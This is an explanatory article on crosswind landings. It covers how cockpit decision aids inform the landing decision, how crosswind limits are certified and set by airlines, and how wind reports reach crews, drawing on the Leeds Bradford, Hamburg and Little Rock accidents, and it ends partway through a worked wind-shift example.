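# Automated Landing Advice and Crosswind Limits: How Cockpit Decision Aids Work and How Pilots Should Weigh Them

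## The landing decision and the systems that inform it

In a crosswind landing, part of the wind blows across the runway rather than along it. Airliners make these landings every day, usually without incident, but a strong or gusty crosswind can push an aircraft off the side of the runway or tip a wing into the ground. *Strong Gusty Crosswinds* (Rosenkrans, 2013) reports that researchers at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR counted more than 280 approach and landing occurrences involving large commercial aircraft between 1990 and 2012 in which crosswind or tailwind was a causal factor.

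The crew decides whether to land, and decision aids are systems that help by providing information, alerts or recommendations. Some display the wind, some calculate the stopping distance, and a few experimental ones suggest an airport. Output that states or implies that a landing on a given runway is acceptable counts as a landing recommendation. The crew must then decide how much weight to give it alongside the latest wind report and the limits in its manuals.

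### From cruise to touchdown at Leeds Bradford

On 20 October 2023, a Boeing 737-800 with 195 passengers flew from Corfu to Leeds Bradford, in northern England, as Storm Babet crossed the region. Two documents from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describe what happened: *Boeing 737-8K5, G-TAWD* (2024) and *Bulletin Correction* (2026), which replaced parts of the 2024 analysis.

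The crew had plenty of time during the cruise to brief the approach at length and discuss diverting to Manchester instead, where the forecast wind direction was more favourable. During the descent, a controller reported a wind from 060° at 19 knots. The crew entered it into the manufacturer's performance tool, which calculates whether the runway is long enough in the given conditions. They later recalled that the result was outside the limits, so they asked to hold (circle near the airport). In 2024 the investigators wrote that they could not reproduce that result with the same tool. The 2026 correction dropped the passage, and it remains unclear why the tool gave the result the crew remembered.

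Holding buys time and costs fuel, and fuel sets the outer limit on the whole decision. In October 2025 a Ryanair crew made three failed landing attempts in Storm Amy before reaching Manchester with about 220 kg left, or some six minutes of flying, as AVweb's *Ryanair Flight Lands With Six Minutes of Fuel Remaining* recounts. (Crosswind was not the trouble that day. AvGeekery points out that the wind lay close to the direction of the runways.)

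As the Leeds crew approached the hold, the controller reported a new wind of 070° at 21 knots, gusting to 33, and added that another 737-800 had just landed. The other landing was weak evidence that they could land safely, since the next aircraft meets different gusts. The crew checked the new wind against their limits and began an approach to Runway 14 using the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft down with radio beams.

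The tower cleared them to land as they passed about 2,000 feet, two or three minutes before touchdown, and gave a final wind report of 070° at 23 knots gusting 37. The gusts produced a 35-knot crosswind on a wet runway, for which the airline's limit was 37. The crew could now either continue or go around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away. The *Airplane Flying Handbook*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's basic manual for pilots, sets a strict standard for continuing, which is that the safe outcome of a landing should never be in doubt. The crew described themselves as "go-around minded", but they found the air smoother than expected and the approach stable, and they continued.

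The commander disconnected the autopilot 45 seconds before touchdown, which left no time for a new calculation. Both the crew and the tower controller described the touchdown as smooth. About 20 seconds later, the aircraft ran off the left side of the runway at about 55 knots. It stopped in mud, and nobody was hurt.

### What a crosswind does to an aircraft

The part of the wind that blows at right angles to the runway is the crosswind component:

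**crosswind component = wind speed × sin(angle between wind and runway)**

A runway's number is its compass direction in tens of degrees, so Runway 14 points to roughly 140° and a wind from 070° meets it at 70°. The crosswind is the wind speed multiplied by the sine of that angle, which is about 0.94, so the 37-knot wind at Leeds produced a crosswind of about 35 knots. A wind 30° off the runway has a crosswind component of half its speed, and at 60° the component is 87%.

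Changing runways can therefore help more than waiting for a lull. On 1 March 2008, the crew of an Airbus A320 bound for Hamburg planned during the cruise to land on Runway 23. By the time they were established on the approach, the wind had strengthened and shifted further across that runway, and the controller offered them Runway 33. The wind components below are calculated from the reported winds and the runway numbers, so they are accurate to within a knot or two.

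| Report | Wind | Runway | Angle | Steady crosswind | In gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, descent | 060° at 19 kt | 14 | 80° | 19 kt | none reported |
| Leeds, near the hold | 070° at 21 kt, gusting 33 | 14 | 70° | 20 kt | 31 kt |
| Leeds, final approach | 070° at 23 kt, gusting 37 | 14 | 70° | 22 kt | 35 kt |
| Hamburg, cruise | 280° at 23 kt, gusting 37 | 23 | 50° | 18 kt | 28 kt |
| Hamburg, final approach | 300° at 33 kt, gusting 47 | 23 | 70° | 31 kt | 44 kt |
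| Hamburg, same wind | 300° at 33 kt, gusting 47 | 33 | 30° | 17 kt | 24 kt |

The A320's manuals listed "33 kt gusting up to 38 kt" as the maximum demonstrated crosswind, the highest crosswind component the manufacturer had shown to be safe in certification tests. The gusts on Runway 23 exceeded that figure, but the same wind would have been well within it on Runway 33.

An aircraft in flight moves with the air around it, so a crosswind carries it sideways unless the pilot corrects. One way to correct is a crabbed approach, in which the pilot keeps the wings level and points the nose far enough into the wind that the aircraft tracks the extended centreline. The sine of the crab angle, between the nose and the centreline, is the crosswind component divided by the airspeed. At 140 knots, roughly the speed at Leeds, a 22-knot crosswind requires a crab angle of about 9° and a 35-knot crosswind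 about 14°.

The alternative is the wing-low method, or sideslip. The pilot uses rudder to line the nose up with the runway and banks towards the wind just enough to stop the drift. The aircraft flies straight down the centreline while banked and lands on the upwind main wheel first. A stronger crosswind requires more bank, which in turn requires more opposite rudder to stop the aircraft turning. If full rudder no longer holds the nose straight, the FAA handbook instructs pilots to land on a more favourable runway, at the same airport or another. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Crosswind landings*, the choice between the two methods depends on how far the aircraft can bank before a wingtip or engine touches the ground, how much roll and rudder control it has, and how strong the crosswind is. Manuals also describe combinations of crab and sideslip, not always consistently. Johann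 Reuss, an investigator at the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, reports in *Airbus A320 wingstrike at Hamburg Airport going around the world within hours* (2013) that the descriptions available to the Hamburg crew were partly contradictory.

If an aircraft touches down still crabbed from the approach, its wheels point the same way as its nose while it travels along the runway, which puts a side load on the tyres. This load grows quickly with the crab angle. By the FAA handbook's figures, a tyre running 10° off its path carries a sideways force equal to half the weight on it. The pilot therefore "decrabs" just before touchdown, using the rudder to turn the nose to the runway heading. At Leeds, where the wind came from the left, this took right rudder. At Hamburg, where it came from the right, the copilot used left rudder and held the sidestick to the right to keep the upwind wing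 from lifting.

Once on the ground, the aircraft can no longer drift with the air, and it behaves like a weathervane. It has more side area behind the main wheels than in front of them, so the wind pushes the tail downwind and the nose swings into the wind. Slowing down makes this worse because the rudder loses force in the weaker airflow and the air meets the aircraft increasingly from the side. With the steady wind at Leeds, the airflow would have met the aircraft about 9° off the nose at touchdown and about 19° off it at 55 knots.

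The Leeds landing went wrong at this stage. About seven seconds after touchdown, the right rudder pedal returned to neutral for two seconds and the nose began to turn left, into the wind. The commander pressed the pedal again, to about 2° on average, which held the heading for a few seconds. But he felt a heavy vibration from the nose gear, where a wheel bearing had probably failed, and he believed pressing harder was turning the nose further left. In Boeing's simulation, holding the centreline took 2° to 3° of pedal at first and 4° as the aircraft slowed. He reached 2.5° of the almost 12° available. The AAIB concluded that the bearing did not physically stop him from using more, and that the nose probably swung left because he used too little rudder to counter the wind.

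Much weaker winds can produce the same sequence. *Prevent runway excursion in crosswind*, published by the turboprop maker ATR, describes 18 landing excursions over five years that shared a pattern. The crosswind component was only 10 to 20 knots, the pilot released the rudder after touchdown, the nose turned into the wind, and the pilot then overcorrected in both directions. Even within the crosswind limit, a safe landing depends on the pilot keeping the control inputs in until the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

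### Who decides, and by what routine

An airliner's two pilots divide the work into two roles. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments, makes standard calls such as "60 knots" during the landing roll, and should speak up when something is wrong. Command does not depend on these roles. The commander was flying at Leeds, while at Hamburg the copilot was flying but the captain chose the runway.

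Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes one pilot, the pilot in command, directly responsible for how the aircraft is operated and gives that pilot the final say. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency demands, but must send the regulator a written report on request. The European Union's common rules of the air, Regulation 923/2012, also give the pilot-in-command final authority and permit a departure from the rules where safety makes it absolutely necessary. A crosswind above the limit is an ordinary reason to divert, and would be hard to call an emergency if the crew has enough fuel to go elsewhere.

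A US airline's dispatcher, who plans flights and follows them from the ground, shares responsibility with the pilot in command for planning and releasing each flight. The dispatcher can send new weather information, suggest an alternate airport, and cancel or replan a flight that cannot continue safely as released. But during the flight, the pilot in command is in charge of the aircraft and crew and responsible for everyone's safety, under the airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

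Controllers pass on the wind, assign runways, and can withhold a landing clearance or order a go-around when the runway is not free. They do not judge whether the wind suits a particular aircraft and crew, so a clearance to land is not evidence that it does. At Hamburg, the captain asked how many aircraft were going around, and the controller said half had in the last ten minutes. When the controller offered Runway 33, the captain said they would try Runway 23 first, and the controller did not object.

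An airport operator can also limit a crew's options by refusing a diversion. In December 2023 a Boeing 787 bound for Manchester diverted to its nominated alternate, East Midlands, which refused it. The crew went on to Birmingham, abandoned one approach because of windshear, declared a fuel emergency and landed after using much of their final reserve fuel, according to the AAIB's *Final Report B788 (G-TUIB), en-route, northern UK, 21 December 2023* (2025).

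Many airlines teach their pilots a routine for such choices called FOR-DEC. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check, as Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Recommendations*. The dash stands for a pause to reflect before deciding. At Hamburg, the facts were gusts of 47 knots and a 50% go-around rate. The options were Runway 23, Runway 33, a hold or a diversion. Runway 33 required a new approach and some delay, but it cut the crosswind in gusts by nearly half.

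Asking about go-arounds was a good way for the captain to collect facts, but he seems to have compared his options poorly. Rosenkrans reports the BFU's opinion that the captain did not consider the lower crosswind on Runway 33 because he did not regard the demonstrated value as an operational limit. The copilot touched down on the left main wheels and bounced, the aircraft rolled 23° to the left, and the wingtip struck the runway. The crew went around and landed safely on Runway 33.

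Nobody can work through six steps in the last 45 seconds before landing. The routine is better suited to cruise or the hold, when a crew can decide in advance how much reported wind will make it go around. After that, the check step only requires the crew to compare each new wind report with that limit.

### What flight-deck systems do

The simplest systems that inform the landing decision display data, such as a wind readout, a weather report, or a map of nearby airports. The crew must notice what matters and work out what it means.

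Other systems alert the crew when a measurement crosses a threshold. On 17 February 2025 a CRJ-900 regional jet crashed on landing at Toronto. Aviation News Online, citing the Canadian investigators' preliminary findings, reports that a "sink rate" warning sounded 2.6 seconds before touchdown. The time left to respond limits how useful an alert can be. The absence of an alert is only weak evidence of safety, because the system covers only the hazards its designers set thresholds for.

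A third group of systems calculates landing performance, as the tool at Leeds did. The AAIB ran the crew's software for the landing conditions and got a required distance of 1,709 metres with maximum automatic braking, against 1,800 metres available. Such a result shows only whether the aircraft can stop in the distance available if the crew brakes as assumed, not whether the pilot will keep the nose straight. But a crew can easily read it as "we can land", which makes it an implied recommendation to land. At Leeds, the result no longer applied once the commander had switched off the automatic braking and stowed the thrust reversers early.

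Recommendation systems go further and rank the options or choose among them. Zhang and colleagues built one for an experiment on diversions with 32 professional pilots. When an emergency occurs, it sorts the surrounding airports and suggests up to three. Another version only highlights possible problems, such as a wet runway, starting during normal flight, instead of suggesting airports. The difference matters because a ready-made answer makes overreliance more likely, which means relying on an aid when doing so makes the decision worse.

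Finally, some systems, such as the autopilot, the automatic brakes and autoland (the function that flies the approach and touchdown), move the controls or apply the brakes themselves. Crews choose to engage these, but other automatic functions operate without crew action. At Hamburg, the A320's flight-control computers roughly halved the effect of the pilots' roll commands as soon as one main wheel had touched the runway, and kept it reduced when the aircraft bounced back into the air. Reuss notes that the manuals did not mention this and that neither the pilots nor the training department knew about it. The manufacturer has since changed the logic in a modification certified in 2012.

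Systems that do the same job can produce their output in different ways. Most equipment in service follows fixed rules. Engineers write the formulas, tables and thresholds, the same inputs give the same output, and an investigator can trace a wrong answer to a wrong input or a wrong rule. A machine-learning program derives its internal settings from large numbers of examples, and nobody writes the individual rules. A language model is a machine-learning system trained on text, and it can answer a question about the wind in fluent sentences whether or not the figure it gives is right. For landing decisions, language models and other machine-learning systems are mainly in trials, and regulators need different methods to approve them than they use for fixed-rule software.

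Any of these techniques can serve any of the five functions, and a product's label is a poor guide to which technique it uses. Zhang and colleagues call their diversion assistant AI, but it evaluates airports against predefined criteria, such as a minimum of fuel remaining on arrival, which the pilots can see and change. Based on that description, its recommendations come from fixed rules, and a pilot who doubts a recommendation can look up which criterion produced it.

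## How crosswind limits are set

A landing aid compares the wind with a crosswind limit, which is usually based on a few landings that the manufacturer's test pilots make on a dry runway before the aircraft enters service. The airline derives its own limits from the result and lowers them for conditions in which the test pilots did not land. A number in a crew's manual may be the crosswind at which a test pilot began to run short of control, but more often it is the strongest crosswind that blew on the test days.

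### The certification minimum

Regulators certify large aeroplanes under Part 25 of the US regulations or under CS-25, the equivalent published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. Section 25.237 covers crosswind in both, and the US version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Wind velocities* (2024), sets the same minimum as the European one. The manufacturer must establish a crosswind component that it has demonstrated to be safe for takeoff and landing on a dry runway. This component must be at least 20 knots or 0.2 VSR0, whichever is greater, but need not exceed 25 knots. VSR0 is the reference stall speed in the landing configuration, roughly the lowest speed at which the aircraft can fly steadily with its landing flaps out.

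**required crosswind = 0.2 × VSR0, with a floor of 20 knots and a ceiling of 25 knots**

For an aircraft with a reference stall speed of 90 knots, the multiplication gives 18 knots, so the manufacturer must show the floor of 20. At 110 knots the requirement is 22. At 140 knots the multiplication gives 28, but the ceiling limits the requirement to 25. Approach speed rises with stall speed, so between the floor and the ceiling, slow and fast aircraft must handle roughly the same crab angle.

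The manufacturer must also establish a crosswind figure for landing with ice on the aircraft, while the takeoff figure for a clean aircraft remains valid in icing conditions. A companion rule, the eCFR's *Directional stability and control*, covers the ground roll. In crosswinds up to the same strength, the aircraft must have no uncontrollable tendency to ground-loop, or swing round on its wheels. When it lands with the engines at idle, the pilot must be able to control it "without exceptional piloting skill or alertness" and keep it straight without using brakes or engine power.

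These winds are modest compared with the 35-knot gusts across the runway at Leeds. A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and a pilots' union reviewed the rule for the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017) and left the minimum unchanged. The group thought the minimum covers a large proportion of operations and that a higher one would make it hard for manufacturers to find strong enough winds in time for certification.

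Van Es (2006), a researcher at NLR, told airline pilots in *Crosswind Certification* that the rule covers only dry runways and does not make clear whether the wind speed includes gusts. The rule also requires the manufacturer only to demonstrate a value, not to find the aircraft's limit.

### The test flights

Manufacturers take the method from the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes*. The guide is advisory, so a manufacturer may propose another way to show compliance with the rule. In the edition van Es examined, the test programme consists of three takeoffs and three landings, at least one of them to a full stop, in a crosswind component no weaker than the required minimum.

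The aircraft should preferably be light, with its centre of gravity towards the rear. Both make the test harder, because a light aircraft presses less firmly on its tyres and a rearward centre of gravity reduces the rudder's leverage. The pilots use normal flap settings, recommended procedures and normal reverse thrust. According to the guide, they should watch the reversers closely, because the air that reversers push forward can disturb the flow over the rudder and make the rudder less effective.

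Engineers take the wind from the aircraft's inertial navigation system, the control tower or a portable ground station. They calculate its component at right angles to the runway and correct it to a height of 10 metres. The height correction is large because, by van Es's figures, the wind at 500 feet is about 50% stronger than at 10 metres.

The aircraft passes or fails on pilots' judgment rather than on a measurement. The test pilot judges how much control remains, how heavy the control forces are, how the aircraft responds to any gusts that day, and how it handles in general. A pilot from the regulator flies along and has the final say. Van Es calls the assessment purely subjective, although the stated standard is that an average pilot should be able to cope. He adds that a test pilot arrives rested and ready for a crosswind landing, while an airline pilot may be at the end of a long night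 flight.

Six manoeuvres by specialists who sought out windy conditions are good evidence that the aircraft has enough control power, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary crews will use that power correctly. The commander at Leeds had plenty of unused rudder, so a test of the aircraft's capability would not have exposed the problem.

### Information or limitation

After the tests, the manufacturer records the demonstrated crosswind in the aircraft flight manual (AFM), the approved document that contains the aircraft's limitations, procedures and performance data. If the test pilots decide that this crosswind does not limit the aircraft's handling, the manual includes it as information. If they judge it to be the strongest crosswind in which the aircraft can safely take off and land, it goes into the limitations section, and every crew must comply with it.

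The Boeing 737-400 has the informational kind. Its manual gives a maximum demonstrated crosswind component of 35 knots, which is not considered limiting on a dry runway with all engines operating. Van Es comments that the aircraft does have a limit, but nobody found it during certification. He says test pilots also judged the demonstrated crosswind not to be limiting for practically every aircraft that American and European authorities certified in the preceding forty years. The exceptions he gives are the Fokker 70 and the Saab 2000 without a modification to its ailerons, which roll the aircraft. Both needed a lot of aileron, particularly after the pilot had decrabbed.

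A regulator can also impose a limit later. In March 2020, a month after a landing incident, the FAA required new flight-manual pages for all Gulfstream G500 and G600 business jets. The pages limited the crosswind component for landing and raised the normal approach speeds, accounting for both steady wind and gusts.

The 2017 working group considered making every demonstrated value binding, which would be simpler for crews, but all its members agreed that a manual should contain a crosswind limitation only where the test pilots had met limiting conditions. They argued that an aircraft shown only to meet the legal minimum may have plenty of control left, so a compulsory limit would penalise the manufacturer for calm weather during testing. To set a realistic limit without strong wind, the manufacturer would have to extrapolate by simulation. Manufacturers differ in how well they can do that,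 and the FAA and Transport Canada do not accept simulation as proof of a demonstrated value above what a pilot has flown.

The group's claim that a limitation would not have appropriately mitigated any of the accidents and incidents it knew of is harder to accept. In the BFU's opinion, the Hamburg captain did not treat the demonstrated value as a limit when he chose his runway. Van Es quotes Irish investigators of a 737-800 crosswind accident, who wrote that lower limits help crews to decide and urged the operator to review its own. Seven of the group's twelve voting organisations were manufacturers, which had a commercial interest in the answer, though the pilots' union joined the consensus. The argument about calm test weather is sound, but it applies only to the manufacturer's manual, and most airlines set limits of their own.

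### Why two aircraft's figures may not be comparable

The maximum demonstrated crosswinds that van Es collected average 30 knots. They vary a good deal between aircraft types and show no significant trend over forty years, which suggests that they depend on more than how well engineers designed the controls.

Some of the variation comes from the weather. A manufacturer chooses a place and a week in which strong wind is likely, and the wind may still disappoint, with no time for another attempt before the certification date. Manufacturers quite often fly further tests after certification to demonstrate a higher value, so an aircraft's figure can rise although nothing about the aircraft has changed. Boeing took its 777X to Lubbock, Texas, where, according to the magazine Flying, it made crosswind landings in winds of 40 to 60 knots while meteorologists tracked the conditions. (Those are wind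 speeds, and the crosswind component would be lower unless the wind blew straight across the runway.)

An aircraft's crosswind figure can depend heavily on how the manufacturer works out the wind. One large manufacturer plotted the crosswind component from the inertial navigation system against time, smoothed the curve by engineering judgement, and read off the value at 10 metres above the ground. At another company, the pilots asked the tower for the wind at about that height, and the engineers used the mean wind the controller gave. Van Es reports that the second company's figure for one of its aircraft would have been at least 10 knots higher with the inertial method.

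Ten knots is a third of the average demonstrated value. An aircraft whose manual lists 25 knots may therefore handle a crosswind as well as one whose manual lists 35, and a pilot who changes types cannot tell from the two numbers alone whether this is so. Van Es does not name the companies or the aircraft, so a pilot cannot correct for the difference.

It can also be unclear whether a published crosswind value includes gusts. The Flight Safety Foundation says that a maximum demonstrated crosswind generally applies to a steady wind, and that some manuals add a gust value if the test crew recorded a significant gust between 100 feet and taxi speed. But the 737-400 manual does not mention gusts, and van Es could not tell whether its 35-knot figure included them. When he wrote, only Airbus gave a gust value.

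Even a figure with a gust value can be read in two ways. The A320's "33 kt gusting up to 38 kt" can mean that the steady crosswind must stay below 33 knots or that the gusts must stay below 38. On the final approach to Runway 23 at Hamburg, the steady crosswind of 31 knots was within the demonstrated value under the first reading, but the 44-knot gusts exceeded it by 6 knots under the second.

Transport Canada objected to this format in the working group for much the same reason. Operators had told it they disagreed about which of the two numbers takes priority. The majority kept the format as acceptable but not preferred, because it describes the wind the test crew encountered and resembles the wind reports pilots receive. The majority also suggested that an explanation in the manual could clear up any confusion. That would help only if manufacturers write the explanation and airlines copy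 it into the documents their crews use.

### What newer guidance changes

Van Es was writing about the guide's first revision, and some of his criticisms have since had an effect. In 2017 a working group of the FAA's Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee acknowledged that certification practice still did not require an evaluation of how gusts affect handling. It drafted new guidance that explicitly treats the required 20 to 25 knots as an average, defines that average mathematically, and explains how to process the data. Manufacturers would also have to assess how gusts affect handling when they document the maximum demonstrated crosswind.

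The FAA has since revised the guide's crosswind material, in a change with pages dated September 2025, in response to several recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). To the extent that the revision follows the working group's draft, it addresses van Es's complaint about gusts and leaves less room for the 10-knot difference between methods. Test results will still depend on how much wind there is on the test days. The rule itself still covers only dry runways and does not require a limit. Many aircraft now in service also have figures from tests under the older guidance, which the revision does not change.

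### How airlines set their own limits

Most airline crews work from their airline's operations manual and rarely open the AFM. The operations manual may be stricter than the AFM but may never allow more than an AFM limitation. Where the AFM gives only a demonstrated value, the airline has to choose its own limit.

Van Es asked operators around the world for their crosswind limits. Most set them at or below the demonstrated value, and most counted gusts, so the peak wind had to be within the limit. All of them adjusted the limit for wet runways and for contaminated ones, meaning those with standing water, slush, snow or ice. Most also considered runway width, since a narrow runway leaves less room to correct a swing, and some adjusted for visibility.

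The reduction for a wet runway varies. *What’s the strongest wind passenger jets can fly in?*, from the pilot-advice site Flight Deck Friend, gives typical 737-800 takeoff limits of about 33 knots on a dry runway and 27 on a wet one. The airline in the Leeds accident allowed 37 knots for landing on a wet runway. Flight Deck Friend is a weak source, and takeoff limits need not match landing limits, but the figures show why a crew should not use another airline's limit.

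Most of the operators set lower limits for less experienced pilots, so the crosswind limit on a flight can depend on which pilot is flying. Van Es cites a US regulation that bars first officers with fewer than 100 hours on the aircraft type from landing in crosswinds above 15 knots.

A few operators allowed crosswinds above the demonstrated value, which is legal if the AFM contains no limitation. Others had no fixed limit and left the decision to the captain. That gives an experienced captain more freedom, but the pilot monitoring then has no agreed number to cite when the wind rises.

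### Figures from simulators

Operators that exceed the demonstrated value can use the manufacturer's guidelines. Boeing produced such guidelines after airlines flying twin-engined aircraft on long routes, far from any airport, asked for more alternate airports to choose from. Its pilots flew the landings in an engineering simulator and its engineers applied their judgement to the results, without flight tests. The simulated wind was steady because gusts were difficult to model, and Boeing left each operator to decide how much gust to accept. Some certification authorities criticised this method. Van Es considered higher limits the opposite of what the Irish investigators had recommended.

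The Flight Safety Foundation likewise distinguishes the "maximum computed crosswind", which reflects the aircraft's design capability, from the maximum demonstrated crosswind. The computed figure may well be right, but it comes from a model.

Limits for slippery runways have a similar basis, which is weaker than most crews probably realise. Certification covers only dry runways, and the authorities require no crosswind flight tests on wet or icy ones. Manufacturers therefore derive their advice from simulator sessions and engineering judgement, and airlines base their reduced limits on that advice.

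A simulator can reproduce an approach fairly well because engineers have flight-test data on how the aircraft responds to its controls in the air. After touchdown, the outcome depends increasingly on the sideways grip of the tyres, which the simulator calculates with a mathematical model of the ground. Van Es judges that this model and the motion and visual cues are usually too poor to justify much confidence in the resulting limits. He expects these limits to differ significantly from realistic values, and in most cases to be too high. He offers no comparison of simulated and real landings to support this, so the size of the error remains unknown.

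Simulators have improved since he wrote, at least in how they reproduce wind. An FAA bulletin on training simulators (2016) cites the 2008 accident in which Continental flight 1404 ran off the side of a runway during takeoff in strong, gusty crosswinds. In 2019 the agency added further guidelines and examples for modelling gusts. More realistic gusts should improve training, but they do not correct a poor model of how tyres behave on slush.

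The FAA and Transport Canada will not accept a simulator result as proof that an aircraft can handle a few more knots of crosswind on a dry runway. Yet crews routinely use simulator-based figures for wet and icy runways, where simulators are least reliable. Those figures are lower than the dry-runway limits and better than none, but nobody has measured in flight how much margin remains when the wind is only just within a slippery-runway limit.

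### What pilots understand by the demonstrated value

During the Hamburg investigation, Germany's accident investigators surveyed 81 pilots at five airlines. EASA's *Aeroplane Operations in Crosswind Conditions* (2014), a safety information bulletin, reports that a "significant percentage" did not clearly understand how the maximum demonstrated crosswind is determined. Some also lacked clear procedures and limitations for using it. The bulletin does not give the percentage, and five airlines are a small sample. But a later NLR study for EASA reached similar results, and the ambiguities in the manuals make the finding easy to believe.

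A pilot who mistakes the demonstrated crosswind value for the aircraft's physical limit may divert when a landing would have been safe, using extra fuel and time. Others may dismiss the value because it is only a demonstrated one, even though nobody may have shown that the aircraft is controllable in a stronger crosswind.

EASA's recommendations address both errors. EASA encourages manufacturers to specify whether a demonstrated value includes gusts. It asks operators to consider publishing their own limits, starting from the demonstrated value unless the AFM contains a stricter limit, and allowing for runway width, runway condition, weather and their own experience. It also advises operators to think carefully about counting gusts and to train pilots in simulators with realistic crosswinds. None of this is mandatory, so a crew cannot assume that its manual follows the recommendations.

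### American Airlines 1420 at Little Rock

Even when the manual states a crosswind limit clearly, pilots still have to bring it into their discussion in the cockpit. On 1 June 1999, American Airlines flight 1420, a McDonnell Douglas MD-82, approached Little Rock, Arkansas, as a thunderstorm moved through the area. According to Van Es's account of the NTSB investigation, the controller reported a wind from 280° at 28 knots, gusting to 44, and the pilots discussed the airline's crosswind limit.

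The captain first gave the crosswind limit as 30 knots, then realised that this was the figure for a dry runway and said the limit for a wet runway was 20 knots. The first officer thought it was 25. He later testified that he had taken the manual out to check, but the captain was confident of his figure and signalled to him to put it away.

The applicable crosswind limit was 10 knots. The runway was wet, and the runway visual range, the distance a pilot can see along the runway, was below 1,800 feet. The crew had corrected for the wet runway but not for the low visibility.

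The error greatly changed which wind angles looked acceptable. A steady 28-knot wind stays within a 20-knot crosswind limit if it meets the runway at about 46° or less. Under a 10-knot limit, the angle can be no more than about 21°, or about 13° if the 44-knot gusts count.

After touchdown the crew lost directional control in the strong crosswind on the wet runway. They had also applied enough reverse thrust to make the MD-82's rudder less effective, a problem the flight-test guide warns test pilots about. The aircraft overran the end of the runway, broke up and caught fire. The captain and ten passengers died. The contributing causes listed by the NTSB included the crew's decision to continue to a landing when the crosswind exceeded the company's maximum.

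The crew never compared the wind with the binding limit, so this accident is weak support for the working group's position, even though the limit did not stop the landing. They compared the wind with figures from memory, which is a poor source for a limit that changes with runway condition, visibility and the experience of the pilot flying. The first officer's instinct to look up the limit was right, and the best time to do so is before the approach.

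### Which figures bind the crew

A crosswind value in knots can be much more binding in one part of the manuals than in another. The last column of the table applies to normal operation, not to emergencies.

| Figure | Who sets it | What it rests on | May the crew exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification minimum, 20 to 25 kt | Regulator | Rule 25.237, dry runway | Yes; it binds the manufacturer, not the crew |
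| Maximum demonstrated crosswind | Manufacturer, with the regulator's agreement | Test flights in the wind available | Yes, unless the AFM or the operator makes it a limit |
| AFM limitation | Manufacturer and regulator | Test pilots' judgement that the value is limiting, or a later order from the regulator | No |
| Computed value or manufacturer's guideline | Manufacturer | Simulation and engineering judgement | Yes, unless the operator adopts it as a limit |
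| Operator limit | Airline | Demonstrated value or guideline, usually with reductions for conditions | No, under the airline's own rules |
| Limit for inexperienced first officers, 15 kt in the US | Regulator; many airlines add their own | Hours on the aircraft type | No, for the pilot concerned |
| Autoland limit | Manufacturer and regulator | Simulations with confirming flight tests | No, when using autoland |

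## How wind and runway reports reach the crew

The wind report that a crew compares with its crosswind limit is always slightly out of date. An anemometer beside the runway measures the wind, software averages the readings, and a controller reads out the result a minute or more before touchdown. According to *Wind Velocity Reporting*, a reference article for pilots and controllers, nobody can know the wind at an aircraft's exact position near the ground unless the air is completely calm. The condition of the runway surface determines which limit applies, and reports on it are often even older.

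### From the anemometer to the radio

Airports usually mount their wind sensors about 10 metres above the ground, the height to which test engineers correct their wind measurements during certification. Most are either ultrasonic sensors or mechanical ones that use spinning cups or a propeller for speed and a vane for direction. Rosenkrans reports that both kinds are accurate to within 2% to 4%, which is less than 2 knots on a 42-knot gust.

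The sensor's position can also affect how closely a wind report matches the wind at the aircraft. A runway may be three kilometres long, and trees or buildings can shelter a sensor mast from wind that reaches the aircraft at full strength. Wind-measuring equipment also varies between airports. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) surveyed wind sources around US airports and listed weather stations, several types of anemometer, windshear detection networks, windsocks, radar and winds derived from aircraft.

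The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, sets the reporting rules in Annex 3 to its founding convention. *Wind information* (2013), published by the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), explains that Annex 3 requires reports for arriving aircraft to give the mean wind direction and speed over two minutes, with any significant variations. The METAR, the routine weather report that crews read before departure and during the cruise, uses a ten-minute mean. In both, the gust is the highest speed in the last ten minutes. ICAO's general rule is to include a gust only if it exceeds the mean speed by at least 10 knots, and to round the direction to the nearest 10°.

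A report of "30 knots gusting 42" combines the average wind speed over the last two minutes with a peak gust that may be nine minutes old. Van Es, the NLR researcher, told Rosenkrans that the average is better understood as a forecast of the wind the aircraft will meet, and that meteorologists chose two minutes because that period keeps the forecast error reasonably small. Many pilots take the average for a live measurement.

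Because of the 10-knot threshold, a wind report can leave out a gust. A 2000 Flight Safety Foundation briefing note gives the example of a 15-knot wind that peaked at 25 knots some minutes ago, which a station reports as 15 gusting 25. If the peak occurred within the last two minutes, it raises the average to 20 knots. The station may then report 20 gusting 25, or just 20 knots, which gives the crew no warning of the 25-knot peak.

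The wind can also change after the controller reports it. On 18 December 2019, a controller at Brest in western France gave the crew of a light aircraft a wind of 170° at 26 knots, gusting to 37, about a minute before landing. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) compared this with weather service data in *Accident to the Diamond DA40 registered F-HPYB on 18/12/2019 at Brest Bretagne*. The one-minute average wind at landing was 39.1 knots, stronger than the gust the controller had reported. The aircraft veered off the runway and lost its left main landing gear.

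Finally, METARs give wind direction relative to true north, while tower reports and the ATIS, the recorded broadcast of airport information that crews listen to before an approach, use magnetic north, as do runway numbers. The difference is only a few degrees in much of Europe but can exceed 15° elsewhere, so a crew using a METAR has to convert the wind direction to magnetic before working out the crosswind.

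### A 20-degree wind shift

Suppose a crew is landing on a runway that points to 270°, and the operator's crosswind limit is 33 knots including gusts. The tower reports a wind from 320° at 30 knots, gusting to 42. A few minutes later, the wind shifts to 340° at the same speeds.

| Reported wind | Angle to runway | Steady crosswind | In gusts | Against the 33-knot limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320° at 30 kt, gusting 42 | 50° | 23 kt | 32 kt | 1 kt below |
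| 340° at 30 kt, gusting 42 | 70° | 28 kt | 39.5 kt | 6.5 kt above |

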